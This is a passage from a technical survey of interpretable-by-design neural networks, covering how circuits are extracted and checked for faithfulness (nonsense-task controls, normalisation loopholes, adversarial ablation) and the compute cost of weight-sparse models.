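Some designs assign experts in advance. Cloud and colleagues describe one by Gururangan and colleagues that gives each domain of training text its own expert in every layer. Switching off an expert gives roughly the model that would have resulted from training without that domain. In MONET (Park and colleagues, 2024), which Golechha and colleagues discuss, the model instead learns during training which kinds of input go to which expert, with the aim of making each expert monosemantic.

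Whether experts can reach that aim depends on how many there are. An expert that is either on or off resembles the single unit in Bricken and colleagues' example, which lowered the loss most by covering two unrelated features. If there are far more kinds of input than experts, training can likewise lower the loss by giving one expert several unrelated kinds.

### Who decides on the division

Researchers who assign modules in advance know what each one is for, but they have to know a sensible division first. Gradient routing will not correct a bad division. The digit network adopted a split that grouped 4 with 0 rather than with 9, although nothing about handwriting suggests that grouping.

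There may be no single right way to divide a network into modules. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al.) grouped units in two ways, by the information they receive from earlier in the network and by their influence on what comes later. Each method gave fairly consistent groups, but the two sets of groups had little in common. In the small example, likewise, grouping by input puts $x_1$ with $x_2$, and grouping by output puts $x_1$ with $x_3$. Tracing where a piece of information goes requires the first grouping, while understanding how the network produces an answer requires the second.

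Letting modules emerge avoids that decision, but researchers must then work out what each module does, and Golechha and colleagues found few clear roles for the modules in the language models they tested. For safety work, a partial division may be enough. Researchers worried about one hazardous topic can route only that topic to its own module and leave the other units alone, which requires labels for that topic but no theory of how to divide the others. The rest of the network remains as hard to interpret as before.

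## Extracting a circuit and testing whether the network uses it

Gradient routing lets researchers choose during training which part of a network will learn an ability. In most networks, they have to look for the units behind a behaviour after training, and the search can return units that the network uses for something else. The finding that weight-sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models comes from such a search, so it is only as reliable as the search.

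### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and put a switch on every node. Each switch has an adjustable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and the node is on when this number is positive. One setting applies to every prompt and every token. Training then adjusts only the switches, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\tau)+\lambda\sum_i H(\tau_i)$$

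Here $H$ is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the nodes that are on, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Gao and colleagues start their search with $\lambda=0.0001$, so keeping a node improves the objective only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001.

A switch is hard to train because a small change in $\tau_i$ usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The researchers therefore run the model with hard on/off switches but compute the gradient as if each switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. Suppose a node has $\tau_i=0.1$. The penalty for keeping the node on lowers $\tau_i$ a little at every step, while the task loss raises it if the node is useful. If the penalty has the stronger effect, $\tau_i$ falls below zero and the node switches off, though it can switch back on later.

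After training, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15. They also rescale and shift the model's final scores to recalibrate the circuit, though they say it is unclear whether this step is principled. They run the search 256 times for each model and task, with different settings. The search finds much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the loss.

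The result also depends on what replaces a deleted node. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, which fixes the node at its average activation over the training data, whereas zero ablation sets it to zero. If a node's activation is always 5, mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation removes a constant that later layers rely on. Mean ablation therefore removes only the information carried by changes in a node's activation, while zero ablation also puts the model in a state that may never have occurred before.

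### Sufficient and necessary

A search that minimises task loss looks only for nodes that are sufficient for the task. Whether the full model needs those nodes is a separate question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a score for each:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

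Here $m$ is average performance on the task, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, $M\setminus C$ is the model without the circuit, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit gets 1 on the first score and 0 on the second. Despite its name, the first score measures only whether the circuit is sufficient for the task.

Suppose the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model scores 0 and the circuit alone scores 3.6. Faithfulness is then 0.9. If the model still scores 3 without the circuit, completeness is 0.75 and other parts of the model can also produce the answer. The three-unit circuit for the word after "mirror" in the Sparse Transformer failed in this way.

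Conversely, a node that keeps the residual stream in its usual range may be necessary for every task but sufficient for none.

Several different circuits can pass the sufficiency test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this non-uniqueness and measures it by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 30 connections with 5 in common have an overlap of 5/55, or about 0.09. When two circuits that pass the test overlap this little, neither is the only explanation of the network's behavior.

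Gao and colleagues ran both tests, and their circuits passed. But a circuit can pass both and still be misleading, because neither test measures whether a node has the same function in the circuit as in the full model.

### Repeating the search on simple English

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. Each had two layers, and the sparsest had 1 nonzero weight in 500. The three tasks were:

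- choosing the pronoun in prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he"
- choosing between "him" and "her" in prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
- deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

At a given task loss, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the two pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes, so this result does not come from the advantage sparse models have in edge counts. The comparison is still rough because the models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights.

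The circuits also looked easy to interpret. In the "him" or "her" task, one attention head attended mostly to the start of the prompt and picked up the gender of the first name. An output of that head then lowered the score of "him" if the name was female. Drori then asked whether the full model worked this way.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No story follows this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "correct" word a probability of about 95% (a loss below 0.05). The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

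A commenter on the post, who had seen similar problems with another method, suggested that this can happen because many nodes in a large network have strong effects that cancel. Suppose that after a male name one node raises the score of "is" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. In the full model these effects cancel, but a search that deletes the second node produces a circuit that predicts "is". A model with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ possible sets of 30, so the search has many combinations to try.

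The gap between 10 and 30 nodes is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the model's own abilities are easier to find than invented ones. Still, a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence by itself that the network uses it. Drori notes that earlier researchers used similar methods to get good performance on image tasks from networks with random weights.

The nonsense task is also a stricter test than the usual comparison with random circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. A circuit found for the nonsense task would probably also beat random circuits, because 30 random nodes are very unlikely to implement the rule. The nonsense task gives the same search a false target, so it measures how well the search can produce a working circuit when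 there is no real one to find.

### Nodes that change their role

Drori also compared nodes' activations in the circuit with their activations in the full model. The circuit for the pronoun task used one attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, this head had no queries or keys, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still solved the task because the search had kept only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other tokens, so an equal average over all tokens mainly carries information about the name. The circuit therefore leaves out the attention pattern that the full model uses to find the name.

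Three nodes in other circuits also behaved differently:

- One node was negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model. This change may be the least serious, since the node separates the two groups in the same direction if it stays near zero on the other names.
- An output of an attention head tracked the gender of the first name in the circuit. At the last token of the full model, where it would have to influence the pronoun, its activation did not depend on the first name.
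- An MLP output distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but at the end of a sentence in the full model it did not.

The last two are clear failures. A person who read only the circuit would give these nodes a meaning they do not have in the model.

Drori also ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was ablated in the full model. The circuits contained few of the 20 most important nodes. The missing nodes often had dense activations that were hard to interpret, and Drori suspects that they mostly keep activations in their usual range. If so, a circuit can fail this strict test of necessity for a reason that has little to do with how the network performs the task.

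### Learning the wrong rule

The "him" or "her" task gave the most direct evidence of a mismatch. All the prompts in the search paired a male name with a female one, so two rules fit them equally well. One copies the gender of the first name, and the other takes the opposite of the second name's gender:

| Names in the prompt | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, then Mia | him | him |
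| Rita, then Alex | her | her |
| Leo, then Alex | him | her |
| Rita, then Mia | her | him |

Alex is a male name in this dataset. The two rules give different answers in the last two rows, where both names have the same gender. The search never used such prompts. On them, the full model (1 nonzero weight in 200) chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 89% when the genders differed. The second rule would score close to zero on same-gender prompts, so the model mostly follows the first.

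Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits had learned the second rule, and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the two names had the same gender. Other runs found circuits that generalised properly, so the explanation a researcher would have reported depended partly on the random seed.

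### The layer-normalisation loophole

One way for a small circuit to reach a low loss is through the normalisation before the model's final scores. In Gao and colleagues' models, this step divides the residual stream by its typical size:

$$\text{norm}(h)=\frac{h}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_i^2}$$

Here $h$ holds the $d$ numbers in the stream and $s$ is called the scale. Suppose $d$ is 100 and the first number, after the division, is the score of the right answer, with the only alternative at 0. In the full model, ten nodes each add 1 to the first number, so it is 10. Each of the other 99 numbers is 3 or −3. The scale is

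$$s=\sqrt{\frac{10^2+99\times 3^2}{100}}\approx 3.15$$

and the score is 10/3.15, or about 3.18. This gives the right answer a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose the circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes, and deleting everything else shrinks the other 99 numbers to 0.3 or −0.3. The first number is 1 and the scale falls to about 0.315, so the score is again 3.18.

| | First number | Scale | Score | Task loss |
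|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 3.15 | 3.18 | 0.04 |
| Circuit with its own scale | 1 | 0.315 | 3.18 | 0.04 |
| Circuit with the full model's scale | 1 | 3.15 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The circuit matches the full model with a tenth of the evidence, and the search would return one node as sufficient. Drori confirmed that the residual stream shrinks in pruned models before the final normalisation.

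Drori prevented this by running the full model on each batch, saving its scales and using them in the circuit. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as expected if the smaller ones had relied on amplification.

Freezing the scales did not reliably produce the right rule. In the larger model, whose residual stream has 3,072 numbers, circuits handled prompts with two names of the same gender better than before. But in the smaller model, which has 1,024, they did worse, which surprised Drori. Drori used the best search settings found for each model and task in all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings may explain part of the difference. It also makes sense that freezing doesn't fully solve the problem, since both pronoun rules fit the prompts with or without it.

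Exact freezing can also make the search unstable. Zhang found that replacing nodes with their averages sometimes made activations much larger than in the full model, and dividing by the old scale then caused numerical overflow. Nine circuits ended up with no nodes. Zhang instead divided by the larger of the full model's scale and the circuit's. If the full model's scale is 3.15, a circuit with a scale of 0.315 is divided by 3.15, and one with a scale of 20 is divided by 20. This avoids both amplification and overflow, but the circuit then depends on a number from the full model.

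Gao and colleagues' procedure rescales the final scores, which could reopen the loophole. Multiplying the frozen circuit's score of 0.32 by 10 restores the original 3.18. Anyone who freezes the scales should therefore skip this step or report the loss without it.

### Putting deleted nodes back

Both the cancelling nodes and the normalisation loophole depend on deleting everything outside the circuit at once. The commenter on Drori's post therefore proposed deleting only some of it. The circuit's nodes always stay on, and each of the others is left alone or ablated at random. Alternatively, an adversary (an optimiser that works against the circuit) picks the combination that raises the loss most:

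$$\min_{C}\ \max_{S\subseteq \bar C}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})$$

Here $\bar C$ is everything outside the circuit, and $S$ is the part of $\bar C$ that the adversary ablates. In practice, $C$ also has to stay small.

In the nonsense example, the circuit keeps the node that adds 3 to the score of "is" and deletes the one that subtracts 3. If the alternative scores 0, the loss is 0.05 when the second node stays off. When that node is restored, the two cancel and the loss rises to 0.69, the same as giving both options equal probability. Random ablation restores the node half the time, for an average loss of 0.37, while the adversary always restores it. If the model really uses a circuit, restoring nodes outside it should have little effect on the loss.

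The commenter adds that freezing the normalisation scales is then unnecessary. This is plausible because the adversary can leave most of the model on, which keeps the residual stream near its usual size.

Letting the adversary choose which nodes to ablate separately for each prompt makes the test too harsh. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each shift the score by 0.1, up or down at random on every prompt. The adversary can keep the roughly 500 nodes that lower the score on a given prompt and ablate the rest, which lowers the score by about 50, so even a correct circuit would fail. If the adversary has to make the same choice for 100 prompts, the random shifts mostly cancel and the average drop is only about 4. With 10,000 prompts it is about 0.4.

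*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this restriction by using a single choice of ablations for each batch. Its reasoning is that people who explain or edit a model care about flaws that appear on many inputs, not about a combination of ablations tuned to a single input. The paper uses a different kind of decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple parts and trains them to preserve the model's behaviour even when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded parts to ablate.

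### Swapping activations

Causal scrubbing, a method by Chan and colleagues, tests the explanation of a circuit as well as the choice of nodes. As Gao and colleagues describe it, it has two requirements:

1. If the explanation treats two activations of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them should not change performance. For the node that records the type of quotation mark, researchers could swap its activation on one double mark with its activation on another.
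2. If the explanation calls a node irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text should not matter either.

Gao and colleagues' circuits meet the first requirement on only some tasks, and in early tests the second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. The researchers defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That seems right for a randomly chosen set of nodes, but a search tries many sets and keeps those that work, so it can find the rare cases where unusual activations help, as the nonsense circuit suggests. Drori used zero ablation, though, which probably makes such cases more common, so mean ablation may be less vulnerable.

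Drori switched from mean ablation to zero ablation early on because it made circuits smaller, but later came to suspect that the larger circuits might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori considers causal scrubbing promising but possibly too strict.

### Copying the model's answers

Most searches reward a circuit for giving the right answer. If the aim is to explain the model, the better target is the model's own answer, mistakes included. The two can differ considerably. Suppose the full model gives the right word a probability of 0.8. A circuit that gives it 0.99 has a task loss of 0.01, much better than the model's 0.22, even though it is a poor description of a model that is often unsure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

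$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the full model's probability distribution and $q$ is the circuit's. The overconfident circuit scores about 0.43, and a circuit that matches the full model's 0.8 scores 0.

Zhang used labels to guide a search for circuits in an image-recognition network. The labels marked pictures of an unrelated class as the target class, a rule the network does not compute. The resulting circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on new pictures with 19% of the nodes. When the labels were random, accuracy on new pictures stayed near chance, at 52.5%. Testing circuits on new pictures of the same kind therefore detects memorised labels, but not a rule that the search invented.

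Copying the model's answers rules out the nonsense task, since the model never predicts "is" on that task. But it would not have separated the two pronoun rules, because the model's answers to the prompts in the search mostly agree with both.

### Prompts of a different kind

Telling those rules apart takes prompts on which they disagree. To write such prompts, researchers first have to think of another rule that fits the data. Holding back a random tenth of the original prompts would not have helped, because both rules would have scored well on those too.

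Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a similar test by correctly predicting the full model's errors on unusual lists, but they tested only one circuit this way.

### Limits of the criticism

Drori's results show that the pruning method can mislead, but Drori says they reveal little about whether weight-sparse training itself is promising. The study covers two-layer models and three short tasks, and does not test whether dense models' circuits are any more faithful. Drori proposes choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

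Some evidence that weight sparsity makes networks easier to interpret does not depend on extracting circuits. The rules for single weights in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* come from otherwise intact models, so a lucky combination of deletions cannot explain them.

The problem also occurs outside pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a post hoc method that replaces a model's MLP layers with more readable units. In a toy model whose true computation was known, the method could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which gave the same output but left the chain out of the explanation.

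### A checklist for extracted circuits

| Check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit in the full model | The model has another route to the answer |
| Run the same search on a nonsense task | The search can build a circuit for a rule the model never learned |
| Compare each node's activations, and each head's attention, in the circuit and the full model | Nodes change their role, or the circuit skips a step |
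| Prevent normalisation and score rescaling from amplifying the circuit | A few nodes stand in for many |
| Restore random or adversarial subsets of the deleted nodes | The circuit works only because of what the search deleted |
| Swap activations that the explanation treats as equivalent | The description of a node leaves out something that matters |
| Use the model's own answers as the target | The circuit corrects the model's mistakes or follows an invented rule |
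| Test on prompts where rival rules disagree | The circuit follows a rule that only fits the original prompts |
| Repeat the search with several random seeds | The explanation depends on chance |

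## What the constraints cost in capability, and when that is acceptable

Even a circuit that passes all of these checks comes from a model trained under a constraint, which usually makes the model less capable. Researchers can report this drop in capability as the increase in loss at equal model size or as the extra compute needed to reach equal loss. The second measure is harder to get but usually more informative.

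### How a small drop can hide a large penalty

The Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues trained has eight times as many MLP units as the dense model it matches in loss. If the width exponent in their formula also holds for dense models, eight times the width lowers the loss by only about 8% ($8^{0.038}\approx1.08$). The effect of capping active units can therefore look large or small, depending on whether it is reported as eight times the width at equal loss or about 8% higher loss at equal width.

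The contrast is sharper on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Most of these researchers work at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Their equations are

$$C=k\ln F+b,\qquad \text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big)$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is the compute used to train it, $b$ is the quality of the training methods, and $k$ is how much capability rises with extra compute. $D$ is a benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The estimated value of $k$ is about 0.168, so a model trained with a hundredth of the compute loses $0.168\times\ln 100\approx0.77$ units of capability.

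GPT-5, the most capable model in their list, scored 2.65, so the loss would bring it down to about 1.88. On two made-up benchmarks with $\alpha=4$, the predicted scores are:

| Benchmark | Full compute | A hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ($D=1$) | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Hard ($D=2.3$) | 80% | 16% |

Someone who ran only the easy benchmark would report a performance drop of about three percentage points. Many tests of brain-like constraints are similarly easy, including the tasks on which Liu and colleagues' networks reached 100% with and without the penalty on connection length.

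### The methods side by side

| Constraint | Largest test | Stated cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few nonzero weights | Models of Python code with tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute at equal capability | Circuits about 16 times smaller; 10–15% of nonzero weights have a robust rule, compared with at most 1.5% in dense models |
| Competition between units (SoLU) | Language models with up to about 50 billion parameters | Equivalent to a change in size of about 5% or less | Interpretable units rose from 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% at 64 layers |
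| Hard cap on active units | Five-layer model of children's stories | 8 times the MLP units at equal loss | Automated score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 |
| No negative numbers (the sparser Sparse CLIP) | 2.2 billion pairs of images and text | 14% more parameters in the image network; retrieval about 4 to 6 points lower | Similarity score of 0.559, compared with about 0.52 for sparse autoencoders; no human test |
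| Penalty on connection length | Small networks and one two-layer transformer | Loss up to 11 times higher on some tasks; no drop in accuracy on others | Loop circuits kept 1.4% of connections, compared with 4.5% under a plain L1 penalty |
| Map-like layout | A finetuned model for images, sound and text | Almost none after finetuning; 3.7% higher loss in a small language model | Related units sit together; single units no more selective |
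| Penalty on connections between groups | Finetuned small language models | Worse performance in Gemma | Smaller circuits in image networks; hardly any specialisation in language models |
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion parameters | Extra finetuning after deleting a module | Removal of a chosen ability |

Only the rows for weight sparsity, SoLU and the hard cap give a penalty at equal performance, so the table can't be used to rank all the methods. The percentages understate the gain from weight sparsity. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, the sparse models had many weights with a large effect on predictions, and most of those were interpretable. The dense models had few such weights.

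The hard cap looks like the best trade-off. The Sparse Transformer's MLP is eight times as wide as the matching dense one but needs only about four times the arithmetic. For each token, a layer multiplies 256 numbers by the weights into 8,192 units, which takes about 2.1 million multiplications. Only 8 of those units pass anything on, so computing the output adds little. The matching dense layer takes about 0.5 million multiplications in total.

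Korznikov and colleagues hope to do better, because mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLPs by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in compute. That comparison seems generous, because a router chooses the experts before the model computes their units, whereas a model with a cap has to compute every unit's sum to find the eight largest.

Memory can also limit how long a model's lists can be. Qin and colleagues could not make Sparse CLIP's lists more than 72 times longer than the original on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, because training compares the lists for a whole batch at once.

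### Why weight-sparse models need so much compute

Weight sparsity has by far the largest reported compute overhead. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models of comparable capability, for both training and use. The overhead is this large even though a model with 999 zeros in every 1,000 weights should need very few multiplications.

Scattered nonzero weights are hard for a GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, to process efficiently. Most of a GPU's power comes from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits (Tensor Cores) perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A Tensor Core program copies a block of up to 128 × 256 neighbouring weights into fast memory and multiplies the whole block. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, only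 about 33 of the 32,768 weights in a full block are useful, but the chip multiplies the zeros too. A sparse model therefore takes about as much computation to run as a dense model of the same total size, which has up to 1,000 times as many nonzero weights. This probably accounts for much of the penalty.

The chip's general-purpose cores can skip zeros, but they do arithmetic more slowly than its Tensor Cores. Based on arithmetic speed alone, they would finish sooner whenever fewer than about 6% of weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they finish sooner only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers also takes time. If the break-even point is 1%, these cores would be about ten times faster than Tensor Cores for a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

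Training also uses extra compute and memory. To update a weight matrix, the computer multiplies two dense matrices and gets a gradient for every position, including the zeros. In a matrix with a million positions and 1,000 nonzero weights, nearly all of these gradients go unused, but the computer has to calculate all the updates to find which weights will be among the largest. AdamW also stores two running averages for every position. Many units die during training and keep using compute while contributing nothing. If half the units were dead, each working unit would take twice as much compute.

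Removing weights gradually also limits how much training time can be saved. More than 1% of weights are nonzero for nearly all of the first half of training, so Tensor Cores remain faster during that period. Even if the second half took no time, total training time would only halve. The largest and sparsest models lose weights over 80% of training, so their training time could fall by at most about a fifth.

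### What better engineering could recover

Gao and colleagues think most of the training problems can be solved. They have tried schedules that remove weights within the first few steps and reached a similar final loss, which would lift the limit on savings. Training could also spread the choice of which weights to keep over many steps, to avoid calculating every gradient at each step. Better ways of restarting units would reduce the number of dead ones.

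Selecting the largest values is already much faster because the training code searches for the right cut-off value instead of sorting all the values, as standard software does. An approximate search would be faster still, but one version hurt training because it grouped the candidates by matrix row, which imposed an unintended structure on the weights.

Other fixes helped less. GPUs have a special mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but it could in theory at most double the speed, and the measured gain was generally smaller. Storing AdamW's averages only for the most important positions made the models noticeably worse. Simpler optimisers would need less memory, but Gao and colleagues list them only as options.

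The range of 100 to 1,000 describes current methods, and better engineering could lower the penalty but not remove it. A chip built for scattered weights needs wiring from any place in memory to any arithmetic circuit, and this wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered weights can't match the efficiency of dense ones on any hardware.

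### The penalty in years

One way to judge a factor of 100 is to compare it with the rate at which training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a penalty of $P$ corresponds to

$$\text{years}=\frac{\ln P}{\ln r}$$

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives $r$ as about 3, from a study led by Epoch AI's Anson Ho. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6.

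The newer estimate from Ho and colleagues is about 6. They measured $k$ in three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with a single recipe, so that differences within a family came from compute. They found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives $e^{0.297/0.168}\approx6$. The estimate depends heavily on $k$. The newest family alone gives about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

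| Yearly improvement | 100-fold penalty | 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

These figures are the number of years by which sparse models lag behind dense ones. If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year and sparsity carries a 100-fold compute penalty, a sparse model would be about as capable as a dense model trained 4.2 years earlier with the same compute. Waiting 4.2 years doesn't close the gap, because dense models improve too.

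The conversion assumes that the penalty stays the same in larger models, although Gao and colleagues observed it only in small models trained on Python code, and that new training methods help sparse models as much as dense ones. It also assumes that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check. It covers only training, while the penalty on use applies to every answer the model gives.

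The lag behind the leading models is shorter in years because their developers also spend more each year. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rises by about 0.55 units a year. A 100-fold penalty lowers capability by 0.77 units, or 1.4 years of progress, which would take a model from GPT-5's 2.65 to roughly the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. A 1,000-fold penalty lowers it by 1.16 units, or 2.1 years, to roughly the level of the original GPT-4 from 2023.

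### Whether there has to be a trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a "myth" that more accurate models must be harder to interpret. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A machine-learned list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

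Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms were within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from models that people could understand, because people could use them to find errors in the data.

Her claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. A language model receives tokens and has to learn its own features and a vast number of facts. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can write working code. The second argument may apply better to language models. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict when their model would fail on long lists. A developer could use such knowledge to improve the training data, though the team did not try this.

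The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different drawbacks. Rudin's claim is about accuracy, and she accepts that interpretable models often take more computation and expert time to build. Gao and colleagues found a trade-off between loss and circuit size among models of the same total size, but larger models with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both. A developer with unlimited compute might therefore give up little accuracy but spend more on computing.

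*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), holds that a model can be readable by design and still perform well. But it lists the question of when constraints help or hinder learning as an open problem. It also notes that, for most such designs, the evidence comes only from small or moderate scales.

### Where the cost is acceptable

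Gao and colleagues at OpenAI call it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models with their weight-sparsity method.

Gao and colleagues consider the constraints' drawbacks acceptable in a research model. In the post announcing the work, they say they eventually want to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which could help develop a general theory of how such systems think. A research model is run on few prompts, so the inefficiency of running it hardly matters.

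The compute needed for training may be manageable too. If the compute needed to match GPT-3 has fallen threefold a year since its release in 2020, it is now about 700 times lower. A sparse model that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one could then match GPT-3 with about 0.14 to 1.4 times the compute that trained the original. The largest training runs have meanwhile grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a leading company could probably afford it. Keeping a model interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is the harder problem.

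Narrow systems that make high-stakes decisions are another candidate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas a single error may be too many in a high-stakes decision. Rudin adds that computing and analysts' time cost less than a flawed model does. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year on computing for a model that reads referral letters, and a readable model would let staff prevent one error a year that costs $300,000. The readable model is worth paying for if it needs 100 times as much computing, which raises the bill to $100,000, but not if it needs 1,000 times as much, which raises it to $1 million.

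The benefit in this example is uncertain because most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short explanation, and no study has tested whether staff catch more errors with such a model. Where the data are a table of meaningful features, a short list of rules takes less compute and is easier to read than any sparse transformer. That leaves text or image tasks that a fairly small model can handle, where capping the number of active units currently looks more sensible than making the weights sparse.

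### The pressure not to pay

If only one company accepted the penalty, it would quickly fall behind. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among others, within about 0.2 units of each other in late 2025. A 100-fold penalty would set a model back by nearly four times that gap. It would also cancel almost three years of growth in the largest training runs, at the fivefold yearly rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and raise the price customers pay for every answer.

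Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. This growth also makes readable models harder to sell, because competing models keep improving.

Rudin describes a different commercial pressure. A company can charge for each prediction of a secret model, but has no obvious way to profit from a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. This pressure matters less for language models, where the main obstacle is compute, because a company could train a readable model and still keep its weights private.

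She proposes a rule that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This rule would have little effect on large language models today, because no interpretable model matches them. Her weaker proposal, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, could apply now. For language models, the report would be more useful if it also included the compute each model needs to reach the same loss, since accuracy on an easy test could hide most of the capability lost by using an interpretable model.

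## Carrying the gains over to large models

Most of the models in which a constraint has produced readable circuits are tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the Sparse Transformer has about 21 million weights in its MLP layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, thousands of times as many. Today's leading models are far more capable, but most of their developers don't publish their sizes. SoLU was tested at about 50 billion parameters, but its gain at that size was too small to distinguish from chance.

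Training a leading model with sparse weights would take far too much compute, so researchers have looked for ways to use the constraints that take less. Some couple a small sparse model to an existing dense one, and others make an already trained dense model sparser. Researchers can also use a small sparse model to check the tools used on large ones.

### Whether sparse and dense models share circuits

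Gao and colleagues hope that transformers of all sizes learn the same basic circuits, whether their weights are sparse or dense. Researchers could then study these circuits in a small sparse model and know what to look for in a large dense one. The evidence so far is mainly that the two kinds of model make similar mistakes, such as failing on long lists. But the dense models that failed this way were only about as capable as the sparse one, so their failures are weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

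Korznikov and colleagues compressed a sparse layer into a dense one an eighth as wide and found that each dense unit's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse units it had absorbed. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings. Compression therefore mixes a sparse layer in an orderly way, which researchers might be able to undo. That would help with ordinary models only if they resemble compressed sparse ones, which this experiment can't show.

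Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They expect the circuits to be extremely large even if simple descriptions exist, because their method explains a model one tiny piece at a time.

### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

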